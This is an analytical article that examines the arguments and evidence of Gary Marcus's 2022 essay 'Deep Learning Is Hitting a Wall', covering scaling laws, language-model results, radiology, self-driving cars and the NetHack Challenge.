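# Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall": its arguments and evidence

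## What did the essay argue?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the science magazine Nautilus on 10 March 2022. He argues that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, will not by itself produce AI that people can trust, and that researchers should combine it with an older technique, symbol manipulation. Marcus later called the essay his "most infamous article" in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

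A neural network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers, with a number on each connection between units. To train one, engineers give it examples and adjust those numbers until its outputs are close to the right answers. Deep learning uses many layers and a lot of data, so that the network learns patterns that nobody programmed into it.

By March 2022 deep learning had an impressive record. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, and two students had won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs by 10.8 percentage points, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers),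 ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training, and people had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones.

OpenAI built GPT-3 by scaling, which means adding parameters, training data and computing power while keeping the basic method the same. Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls predictably as those inputs grow. Such patterns are called scaling laws. Optimists hoped that following them would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do.

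Marcus had long doubted this. He studied the mind under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and in 1992 the two proposed that children learn the English past tense with a rule (add *-ed*) plus something like a neural network for the irregular verbs. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued more broadly that human thought needs abstract rules over variables, as he recalls in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), an earlier Nautilus essay. He also founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. In *Deep Learning* (2018), four years before this essay, he wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall".

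### The argument in six steps

The essay moves back and forth between anecdotes, history and technical points. In logical order, the argument goes like this:

1. Deep learning recognises patterns, and that suits jobs where mistakes are cheap. Marcus's phone found an unlabelled photo of a rabbit because it resembled other rabbit photos. The phone also mixes up baby pictures of his two children now and then, which costs him nothing.
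2. It fails on outliers, cases that differ substantially from the training examples. One system took an apple for an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. In radiology or driving, a single error can kill someone.
3. Language models have the same weakness underneath their fluency. GPT-3 wrote grammatical text about almost anything, yet Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis caught it out on everyday situations.
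4. Scaling will not cure this. What improves with scale is word prediction, which is different from comprehension. And the scaling laws are only observations, which may stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably did.
5. Symbol manipulation supplies what is missing, because its rules also work on unfamiliar cases.
6. Symbols have failings of their own, so the best way forward is a hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system that combines them with neural networks.

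Step 4 matters most. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, picks out the two paragraphs behind it as central to the essay. They contain two separate arguments, one about Moore's law and one about comprehension. If loss kept falling forever, the first would be wrong, but the second would still hold, because it is that lower loss does not amount to understanding.

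There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. Someone could accept that bigger networks won't be enough and still conclude that networks need a new idea that doesn't involve symbols. Hinton held roughly this view in 2020.

### What symbols are supposed to add

Marcus means two things by symbol manipulation, and he blames much of the field's confusion on mixing them up. The first is having symbols, which are just codes, such as 01000001 for the letter A in the ASCII standard. The second is processing them with something like algebra. He grants that neural networks arguably have symbols already, since they commonly assign each word its own list of numbers, so the dispute is about the algebra-like processing.

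The essay explains that algebra has variables (x and y), operations (such as +) and bindings, which attach a variable to a value. In the equation x = y + 2, if y is bound to 12, x is 14. The rule doesn't depend on which values have been tried before, so binding y to 7,000,413 gives 7,000,415 even if no computer has ever done that sum. Ordinary software relies on this. For example, the copy command in a word processor works on any passage in any document, including one typed a second ago.

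A network that learns from examples has no such guarantee. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) describes an experiment he first published in 1998. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but when he gave it 1111, it typically answered 1110. The last digit had always been 0 in training, so the network had learned to put a 0 there whatever the input. A person sees that the output equals the input and applies that rule to every digit. Adding layers or units to the network did not help.

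That example shows clearly how generalising by similarity can go wrong, but it uses one old and very simple kind of network. Marcus notes that success depends heavily on how one sets up the problem, and in 2018 he acknowledged that nobody had formal proofs of deep learning's limits. The evidence for step 5 is therefore a pattern of failures and the track record of ordinary software.

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton give the other side's account of generalisation in *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing Award lecture. They point out that if a network represents Tuesday and Thursday by similar vectors (lists of numbers), whatever it learns about one carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule. They also list test examples unlike the training examples among the field's open challenges. So the two camps agree, at least in part, that step 2 describes a real problem, but they disagree about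 how to solve it.

### The case for hybrids

Marcus wants to combine symbolic methods with learning from data. He concedes that purely symbolic systems are sometimes clunky and have done badly at recognising images and speech. His clearest example in favour of learning from data is spell-checking. Programmers used to write rules about how people make typing errors, such as swapping adjacent letters. The computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that, with enough data, they could skip the rules and look at how users correct themselves. If many people search for "teh book" and then for "the book", a program can learn the correction from the logs. But Google also corrects "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", even though probably no user had made that error before. Marcus thinks it "blazingly obvious" that one would want both methods.

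He then gives four reasons for hybrids, and they are not equally good.

Marcus writes that much of the world's knowledge, from recipes to history, exists mainly in symbolic form, and that pure deep learning is an attempt to relearn everything from scratch. That description is accurate for systems that learn a board game from nothing, but not very accurate for GPT-3, which learned from human writing. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without looking anything up. Marcus's point holds only in that a network stores such knowledge less exactly than a database does.

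The second reason, that deep learning struggles even with arithmetic, had solid support in 2022. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that GPT-3 could add two- and three-digit numbers but did poorly with large ones. It also reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates closely with how often the numbers appear in text, as one would expect of a system that relies on past examples. The survey gives a more mundane cause as well, that these models split large numbers into unpredictable pieces before processing them. Larger models did significantly better, which supports the case for scaling.

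Marcus's third reason is that symbols are better for reasoning through complex scenarios, doing exact arithmetic, representing how parts make up wholes, and querying large databases. They are also well suited to formal verification, in which engineers prove that a design meets its specification, as chip makers routinely do. This is probably the strongest of his four reasons, since it describes what ordinary software already does.

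The last reason is that neural networks are black boxes, whose decisions even their makers often cannot explain. A hybrid only partly helps. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, write that one can follow the symbolic half of such a system step by step, but not how the neural half arrived at the symbols. In their example, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because the car stops either way. This does no harm until someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

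Marcus cites two systems from the AI company DeepMind as proof that hybrids of symbolic methods and neural networks work. One of them, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a fair example. It searches a tree of possible moves, a symbolic method that dates from the 1950s, and uses neural networks to judge positions. Marcus writes that neither part would have been enough alone.

AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more doubtful example of a hybrid. Marcus calls it one because it combines deep learning with carefully constructed symbolic representations of molecules in three dimensions. (He also says it works from nucleotides, the units of DNA, but its input is amino-acid sequences.) Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, call it a neural network and say they built physical and biological knowledge into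 the design of the learning algorithm. For instance, they arranged some of its operations around triangles of amino acids, because distances in real space must satisfy the triangle inequality. This design uses human knowledge, but it is less clear that it is symbol manipulation in the sense of x = y + 2.

The word "hybrid" is still loosely defined. The survey *Neurosymbolic AI* (2020) credits Marcus with at least trying to define it. In a post on X, Marcus (2026) counted the coding agent Claude Code as a hybrid because it uses code interpreters and runs inside ordinary software. A definition that broad makes the prediction in step 6 much easier to fulfil.

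### Hinton's quarrel with symbols, as Marcus tells it

Much of the essay is about why the field turned away from symbols, which Marcus blames on "bad blood". He says the hostility dates back to the 1950s and got much worse in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of early neural networks and enthusiasm for them cooled for over a decade. In 1990 Hinton published a special journal issue that aimed to bridge the two approaches, but he later soured on the project. At a Stanford workshop in 2015 he compared symbols to the aether, the medium that physicists once wrongly thought light needed. When Marcus asked him about the talk during the coffee break, Hinton told him to go away. He later advised European Union leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus says he never fully understood why Hinton changed his mind,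 and passes on two guesses: Hinton's memory of being dismissed himself, and the success of deep learning.

This is one side's account of a dispute, and Marcus's own source complicates it. He quotes Hinton telling MIT Technology Review that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything", but Hinton went on in the same sentence to call for "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". In the same interview, Hinton called the symbolic approach "a perfectly reasonable thing to try", though he expected it to fail because he thinks symbols exist in the outside world while the brain works internally on big vectors. The essay leaves out this scientific reason, which Marcus may find unconvincing.

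### The title and the text

The text is more cautious about timing than the title, which states flatly that deep learning "is hitting" a wall. Marcus writes that we "may already be running into scaling limits" and are "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He gives no date for the wall and does not say that progress will stop. He ends by saying he is more optimistic about AI than he had been in 40 years, because interest in hybrids was growing.

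Marcus hedges much less about whether deep learning is sufficient by itself. He writes that it will turn out to be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires, and that no single approach "will ever be enough on its own". The subtitle asks what it would take for AI "to make real progress", which suggests that it wasn't making any. The title and subtitle thus encouraged readers to take the essay as a claim that AI had stalled, and that reading persists. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) lists the essay as the first of several announcements that deep learning had hit a wall.

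Marcus's later summaries mostly match the essay, though they are sharper in places. In March 2024 he said he would slightly soften the title. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, written in February 2025, he says he had been "agnostic" about how many more big leaps were coming, and the essay makes no forecast on that. In the 2026 post he says the essay was only about whether scaling language models alone would reach AGI, not about AI's upper limits. That is a fair summary, though the passage on scaling uses the looser terms "true AI" and "genuine comprehension". He was wrong to tell Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in the essay. His own 2018 paper opens with a quotation from the Google researcher François Chollet, who said that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in vision and speech.

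The essay's claims also differ in how far evidence can settle them:

| Claim | What would settle it |
| --- | --- |
| Scaling is nearing diminishing returns | Results from larger models, set against the earlier trend |
| Larger models become more fluent but no more trustworthy | Tests of truthfulness and toxicity at several model sizes |
| Networks fail on outliers and at arithmetic | Problems that differ from the training data in known ways |
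| Hybrids beat either part alone | Removing one part and testing again, given an agreed definition of "hybrid" |
| Deep learning is a tiny part of trustworthy AI | Partly a matter of definition: how reliable is "trustworthy", and how large is "tiny"? |
| Better word prediction is not "genuine comprehension" | Depends on what comprehension means |

Marcus had been more concrete about comprehension in earlier work. In 2020 he described "deep understanding" as the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions (who, what, where, why, when and how). In 2014 he had proposed a test in which an AI watches a film and explains why the characters acted as they did, or why a line is funny. Either could count as a test of comprehension, but he includes neither in the essay. He warns instead that benchmarks are among the field's biggest problems and that chatbots can game the Turing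 Test, and a reader who shares that distrust can discount almost any good score.

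## Did the evidence show that scaling was reaching its limits?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. They found that loss falls as a power law in three things: the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and the computing power used in training, or compute. For parameters, when there is plenty of data, the formula is

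L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion for their data. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, so it falls by about 16%. For a model with 1 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.38, for 10 billion 1.99, and for 100 billion 1.67. The smallest of these models is about as unsure of the next token as someone guessing among 11 equally likely options, and the largest as someone guessing among five. (Researchers call that number of options the perplexity, and its logarithm is the loss.) Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.38, and adding the next 90 billion lowers it by only 0.32. To halve the loss, one would need about 9,000 times as many parameters.

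The Nautilus essay describes this as a finding that more data makes a better network. That is correct, since ten times the data cuts the loss by about 20%, but it leaves out parameters and compute. The essay also reverses the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times bigger and give it only about twice the data.

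"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported no sign of the trends bending, but said that they must level off eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable. Its recipe adds data so slowly that, at some model size, the predicted loss drops below what so little data could support. The paper estimated that this happens at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, a range that already included GPT-3, with 175 billion. By that estimate, Marcus's suggestion in 2022 that the field might be running into limits was not outlandish.

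Marcus's two objections to the scaling laws were not new to the researchers who studied them either. The first is that predicting words is not comprehension. Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether lower loss would make models better at "relevant language tasks", though they suspected that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden jumps in ability. The second is that the laws are only observations and may fail. They are still regarded as observations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem. But an observation can still be good for prediction, as with Moore's law, the essay's own comparison, which held for decades.

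### Three kinds of wall

People have meant at least three things by a "wall", and much of the argument since 2022 comes from sliding between them:

- **Diminishing returns:** each extra unit of compute buys a smaller improvement.
- **A broken trend:** loss stops falling as fast as the scaling law predicts.
- **A disconnect:** loss keeps falling, but models stop getting more useful.

Diminishing returns were never in doubt, because a power law implies them. Marcus warned of them, but Kaplan and colleagues had already described them in their discussion section. A break in the trend would have been news in March 2022, but Marcus offered no evidence of one. He instead cited two papers on how models of different sizes behave, which bear on whether there was a disconnect.

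### What bigger models did better, and what they didn't

Marcus cites DeepMind's work on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to support his claim that scaling "starts to falter" on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared Gopher with five smaller models, down to 44 million parameters, on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best smaller model by more than 25% on 79 tasks and failed to improve on only 16. Marcus doesn't mention these results, but he was writing about where he thought scaling fell short, so his four examples are a fairer test of his claim.

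Marcus was right about reasoning. Scale made little difference to arithmetic and algebra, and on some tests Gopher did worse than much smaller models. On a task that involved working out the order of events, the 44-million-parameter model scored 30% and Gopher scored 19%. On another, judging whether an argument is logically valid, every model from the smallest to the largest scored about 50%. Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, which is close to what Marcus wrote.

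The evidence on common sense is mixed. Scores rose with model size on all four main tests, and Rae and colleagues attributed the modest gains largely to the smaller models already being fairly good. But GPT-3, Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters scored nearly the same on two of the tests. Rae and colleagues thought that even bigger models might not help much there, but wanted more evidence before concluding this.

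The effect of scale on toxicity depended on the prompt. When given toxic text to continue, larger models were more likely to produce toxic text themselves, although this levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. Without such a prompt, toxicity was low and did not rise with size. Larger models were also better at recognising toxic text, while the small ones did no better than chance. These results give little support to the idea that scale would make a model's language less toxic, but they don't show that toxicity simply gets worse with size.

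On truthfulness, the Gopher results contradict the essay. TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions. In several earlier families of models, including GPT-3's, larger models had done worse on it, presumably because they were better at imitating what people write, but in Gopher's family larger models did better. In the multiple-choice version, where random guessing scores 22.6%, the model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 21.7% and Gopher 29.5%, or 43.7% after seeing ten examples. These scores are still low. Marcus could have cited the earlier families for his claim, or Gopher's results on a fact-checking test. Models had to tell false claims from claims they lacked the information to judge, and scores stopped improving at about a billion parameters.

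The comparison is also limited because DeepMind trained all six models on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens. It therefore tested what happens when parameters and compute grow but data doesn't, which Kaplan and colleagues had warned leads to diminishing returns. Some of the faltering may have happened because Gopher was trained on too little data, not because scaling was failing.

The essay's other source is about LaMDA, a family of Google models built for conversation. According to Marcus, it concluded that bigger models are more fluent but "no more trustworthy". In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge whether replies from models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. Among the replies that made claims about the world, they also measured groundedness, the share that known sources support. They then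 fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case several thousand dialogues that crowdworkers had rated or corrected.

| Share of replies that were | 2 billion parameters | 137 billion parameters | 137 billion, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible | 76.6% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 46.5% | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 10.8% | 15.8% | 25.7% |
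| Safe | 84.8% | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 45.0% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

With scale alone, groundedness rose by 13 points, more than any of the three measures of quality, and the share of unsafe replies fell by about a fifth, so "no more trustworthy" is not a fair summary of these numbers. In fairness to Marcus, the abstract says that scaling alone brought smaller improvements in safety and factual grounding, and he seems to have taken "less" improvement to mean none. The safety results come closest to supporting him, because nearly all of the improvement came between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and going from 8 to 137 billion added only half a point. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, since a model that learns to predict text also learns from the unsafe parts.

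Fine-tuning made the models trustworthy much faster than increasing their size did. The smallest model with fine-tuning was safer than the largest one without it (93.8% against 88%). Groundedness depended on both, rising among fine-tuned models from 53% at 2 billion parameters to 73% at 137 billion. Part of that improvement came from training the models to use a search engine, a calculator and a translator. These results support Marcus's view that scale alone was not enough, but they give much less support to the view that deep learning was the obstacle, because fine-tuning is also deep learning.

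### From Chinchilla to reasoning models

Within four weeks, two new models made the essay's evidence look dated. One was Chinchilla, which DeepMind presented in late March 2022. It used about as much compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training data, and it beat Gopher on most tasks. Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong to favour size so heavily, and Marcus's emphasis on data turned out, by accident, to be more accurate than the paper he was summarising. Chinchilla also undercut the 2020 estimate of where the scaling trends would end, because that estimate depended on training data growing slowly.

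In early April, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. It did especially well on multi-step reasoning, where Gopher had gained least, when researchers prompted it to write out its intermediate steps. That result combined scale with a new technique, and most later progress has also been hard to credit to scale or new techniques alone.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It reported that it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the trend in loss had not broken. GPT-4 was also clearly more useful than GPT-3, which is evidence against a disconnect between loss and usefulness. Marcus later called GPT-4 "one more huge advance".

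The strongest evidence for Marcus's argument came at the end of 2024. News outlets reported that OpenAI's next big model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a prominent believer in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) had plateaued. By then OpenAI had released o1, the first of its reasoning models. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching right answers, and the models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply. They therefore use more compute on each question rather than depending only on a larger network.

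In February 2025 Marcus argued that all this vindicated him. Pure scaling had not reached AGI, and well-known people in the industry, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, were now saying that scaling laws are not laws of nature. If companies needed reasoning models to make further progress, they had needed a new technique, as he had said they would. He also said that there had been one big leap since the essay and no GPT-5, and that hallucinations and reasoning errors persisted. The leading companies were close to one another in performance and were cutting prices, which he took as a sign that nobody could pull ahead by scaling. He conceded that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. In December he wrote more bluntly, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, "I said it would never work. It didn't," referring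 to the idea that scaling alone would reach general intelligence, which he described as his target.

Progress did not stop after Marcus's essay, and by some measures it sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a person, before models fail at it more often than not. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which that length doubled about every 3.5 months for recent models, compared with every 7 months in the original estimate. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, up from about threefold. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed none. That test gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

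In January 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) described the latest models as only incrementally better, but said the improvement suddenly made it possible to solve much harder coding problems. This is one user's impression, though it fits what Kaplan and colleagues had suspected, that small changes in a measurement can hide large changes in what a model can do.

This reply refutes the claim that AI had stalled, but not the narrower claim about scale alone, because reasoning models are more than scaled-up versions of GPT-3. It is unclear why companies changed course. Marcus infers that scaling had failed. Another explanation is that scaling still worked, but by 2024 a dollar spent on reinforcement learning improved models much more than a dollar spent on a bigger network. In that case, the industry turned away from pretraining for the time being even though pretraining hadn't reached its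 limit.

### The loss figures of 2026

For years, outsiders couldn't check whether scaling was reaching its limits because the companies kept their loss figures private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should track progress by perplexity, because most of what they do is harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. This is almost the opposite of Marcus's first objection.

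The loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

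The slower line on that graph drops by only about 0.07 in more than three years, which is less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So it looks as if OpenAI made little progress in pretraining for a long stretch after GPT-4, and the slowdown reported in 2024 was real. But the slowdown ended, and Raschka (2026) takes the new data as confirmation of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. For 2026, that is hard to dispute.

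The essay's target was scaling, and most of the improvement during the years of slow pretraining probably came from elsewhere. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and he credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve also falls over time, but he noted that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Marcus was therefore right that loss leaves out something important, but he expected the missing piece to be symbols, and here it is the effect of more training.

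The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, supports the same conclusion. According to the blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), the best score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar speed-up in late 2025, which may be the same change arriving later.

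Scale and method are much harder to separate for 2026. If the 2020 exponent for compute (0.05) still applied, the recent fall in loss would take roughly fifty times more compute every year. The exponent comes from older methods and a different kind of text, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that OpenAI also found better ways to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who also thinks that more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the speed-up. However, in *gw's Shortform*, a response to METR on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that in 2026 it fixed the problem, applied two years of saved-up research and used the larger computers it had acquired in the meantime. On that account, the rapid fall in loss is mostly OpenAI catching up, and it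 won't last.

The loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but the Epoch index did not. METR researchers have suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is still a hypothesis. If the gap persists, it would be a mild form of the disconnect, with loss improving faster than ability. It would not be a wall, since both are still improving. The mathematical results are also strong evidence that lower loss continues to bring useful new abilities.

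OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, so it can't show how much of this is due to scale. A scaling law relates loss to parameters, data or compute, and one would need those figures for each of the 13 models to tell whether the old law held, failed or was replaced by a better one.

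## Do radiology, self-driving cars and NetHack support the argument?

Besides the scaling papers, Marcus cites radiology and driverless cars, two fields where people had made big promises, and a contest in which hand-written programs beat neural networks at the computer game NetHack.

### Radiology

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus opens his 2022 Nautilus essay with this forecast and replies that "not a single radiologist has been replaced".

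Hinton combined two predictions, that software would read scans better than radiologists and that radiologists would therefore have no work. Marcus's reply is about jobs, which depend on much more than how well software reads a scan. Radiologists also perform biopsies, advise other doctors and decide which scan a patient needs. If reading scans gets cheaper, doctors may order more of them.

Marcus complains that radiology software sometimes misread dirt on an image, which a radiologist would recognise as a glitch, and that it worked almost entirely from images and ignored the patient's written history. The second complaint has less force now that language models can take in images and notes together.

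The forecast about jobs has been inaccurate so far. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and that they were using over 250 AI models. US hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

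The forecast about reading scans looks better, though it was early. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists instead of one. Screening with the software found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. This fits the essay's remark that humans and machines "complement each other's strengths". But the software used deep learning, and it did well at a task where mistakes can kill, the kind of task for which Marcus thought deep learning least suitable. None of this bears much on whether AI needs symbols, since nobody in these cases compared a neural network with a hybrid.

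### Driving and the outlier problem

The essay's evidence on driving is a single incident. A Tesla in "Full Self Driving Mode" came upon a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. It recognised neither the person nor the sign, and the driver had to take over. Marcus thinks the scene was too far from anything in the training data, because the sign partly hid the person and wasn't at the roadside, where stop signs usually are. That is plausible, but he couldn't check it because Tesla doesn't publish its training data. He also warns that tens of billions of dollars could be wasted if scaling doesn't lead to safe driving. His case would have been stronger if he had gone through the industry's missed deadlines.

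The more general argument is that a network can do very well on average and still fail on outliers, or rare cases. Any one odd scene is unlikely, but there are so many kinds that a fleet of cars driving millions of miles keeps encountering new ones. More data will cover only some of them. A person copes by working out what is going on, for instance that somebody standing in the road with a stop sign wants traffic to stop.

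The two image-recognition systems Marcus cites made mistakes for different reasons. OpenAI's CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was attached to it. CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, in which a visible word is usually a good clue to the caption, so it gave the word more weight than the fruit. Google's Inception labelled an overturned bus on a snowy road as a snowplow because it had learned from photographs in which buses are nearly always upright.

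In all three cases the system failed to recognise what was in front of it. A rule like "stop at stop signs" doesn't help a car that hasn't detected the sign, and Marcus concedes that symbolic systems have been poor at recognising images. Symbols might help the car decide what to do next, for example through a rule against driving into anything it can't identify. So outliers are a good reason to be careful about deep learning in cars, but they give less support to the idea that symbols would solve the problem.

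When the essay came out, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had been selling driverless rides in the suburbs of Phoenix for more than a year. Marcus doesn't mention this. In March 2024, looking back on the essay, he wrote, incorrectly, that there had been no commercial rollout. By then Waymo was also charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, although a service in a couple of cities was far less than the industry had promised.

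Waymo reported in February 2026 that the service had grown to more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo estimated human drivers would have had in the same places. These are the company's own figures, but the difference is large. Human drivers also make fatal errors, so self-driving cars should be judged by how often they make them compared with humans. The essay's standard, that deep learning is "just not good enough" when one error can kill someone, is weak because it omits this comparison.

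Self-driving cars still have trouble with outliers. In October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, misjudged the type of collision, and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion, so Marcus's warning about wasted money came true for at least one company. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with their stop signs out.

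It is hard to say whether deep learning alone produced the successes. Waymo uses neural networks to recognise objects and predict how they will move, but it also relies on detailed maps, laser sensors, radar and remote staff who can advise a car when its software can't interpret a situation. Tesla has moved closer to pure deep learning. In 2024 it replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo was well ahead at that point, as Marcus would predict. But Tesla's cars also lack laser sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hand-written parts.

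### The NetHack Challenge

NetHack gives a more direct comparison, since programs with and without neural networks played the same game under the same rules. NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world in text characters. The player picks a role, such as Valkyrie or Tourist, and must descend about 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back up and out. Winning is called ascending. The computer generates a new dungeon for every game, and death is permanent. Good human players often depend on long guides by other players.

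*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a contest that Facebook and its partners ran in 2021. The contest drew 483 registrants and 631 submissions. The leading teams advanced to a final round, where each submission played 4,096 games in roles the organisers assigned. The organisers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median in-game score.

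The NetHack Challenge (2021) organisers counted over half a million evaluation games without a win, so entries were ranked by score. Programs without neural networks took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, almost three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural category, which is where the essay's "3 to 1" comes from. NetHack players call a score below 2,000 a beginner's, while human games that end in a win average nearly 7 million. The essay's caption calling NetHack "easy for symbolic AI" is therefore badly wrong.

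AutoAscend's programmers wrote its knowledge of the game by hand. One part of the program reads the screen and records what it finds, including the levels the character has left, the contents of the character's bag and the age of each corpse. The other part chooses among strategies, which are routines for particular jobs, and a more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the program switches to fighting, and if the character's health gets too low, it switches to healing.

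In a fight, AutoAscend considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, and it can also wait or write "Elbereth", a word that scares off many monsters. A hand-written formula gives each action a score, and the program takes the highest. To estimate damage it uses calculations from NetHack's own code and data from the players' wiki. Its rules for food are simpler:

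1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat rations.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but wait at least 500 turns between prayers.

RAPH combined hand-written rules with a neural network. The rules handled eating, exploring and managing equipment, while the network, trained by reinforcement learning, controlled fighting when a monster came close. Even the network used features of the map and the monsters that RAPH's developers had chosen by hand.

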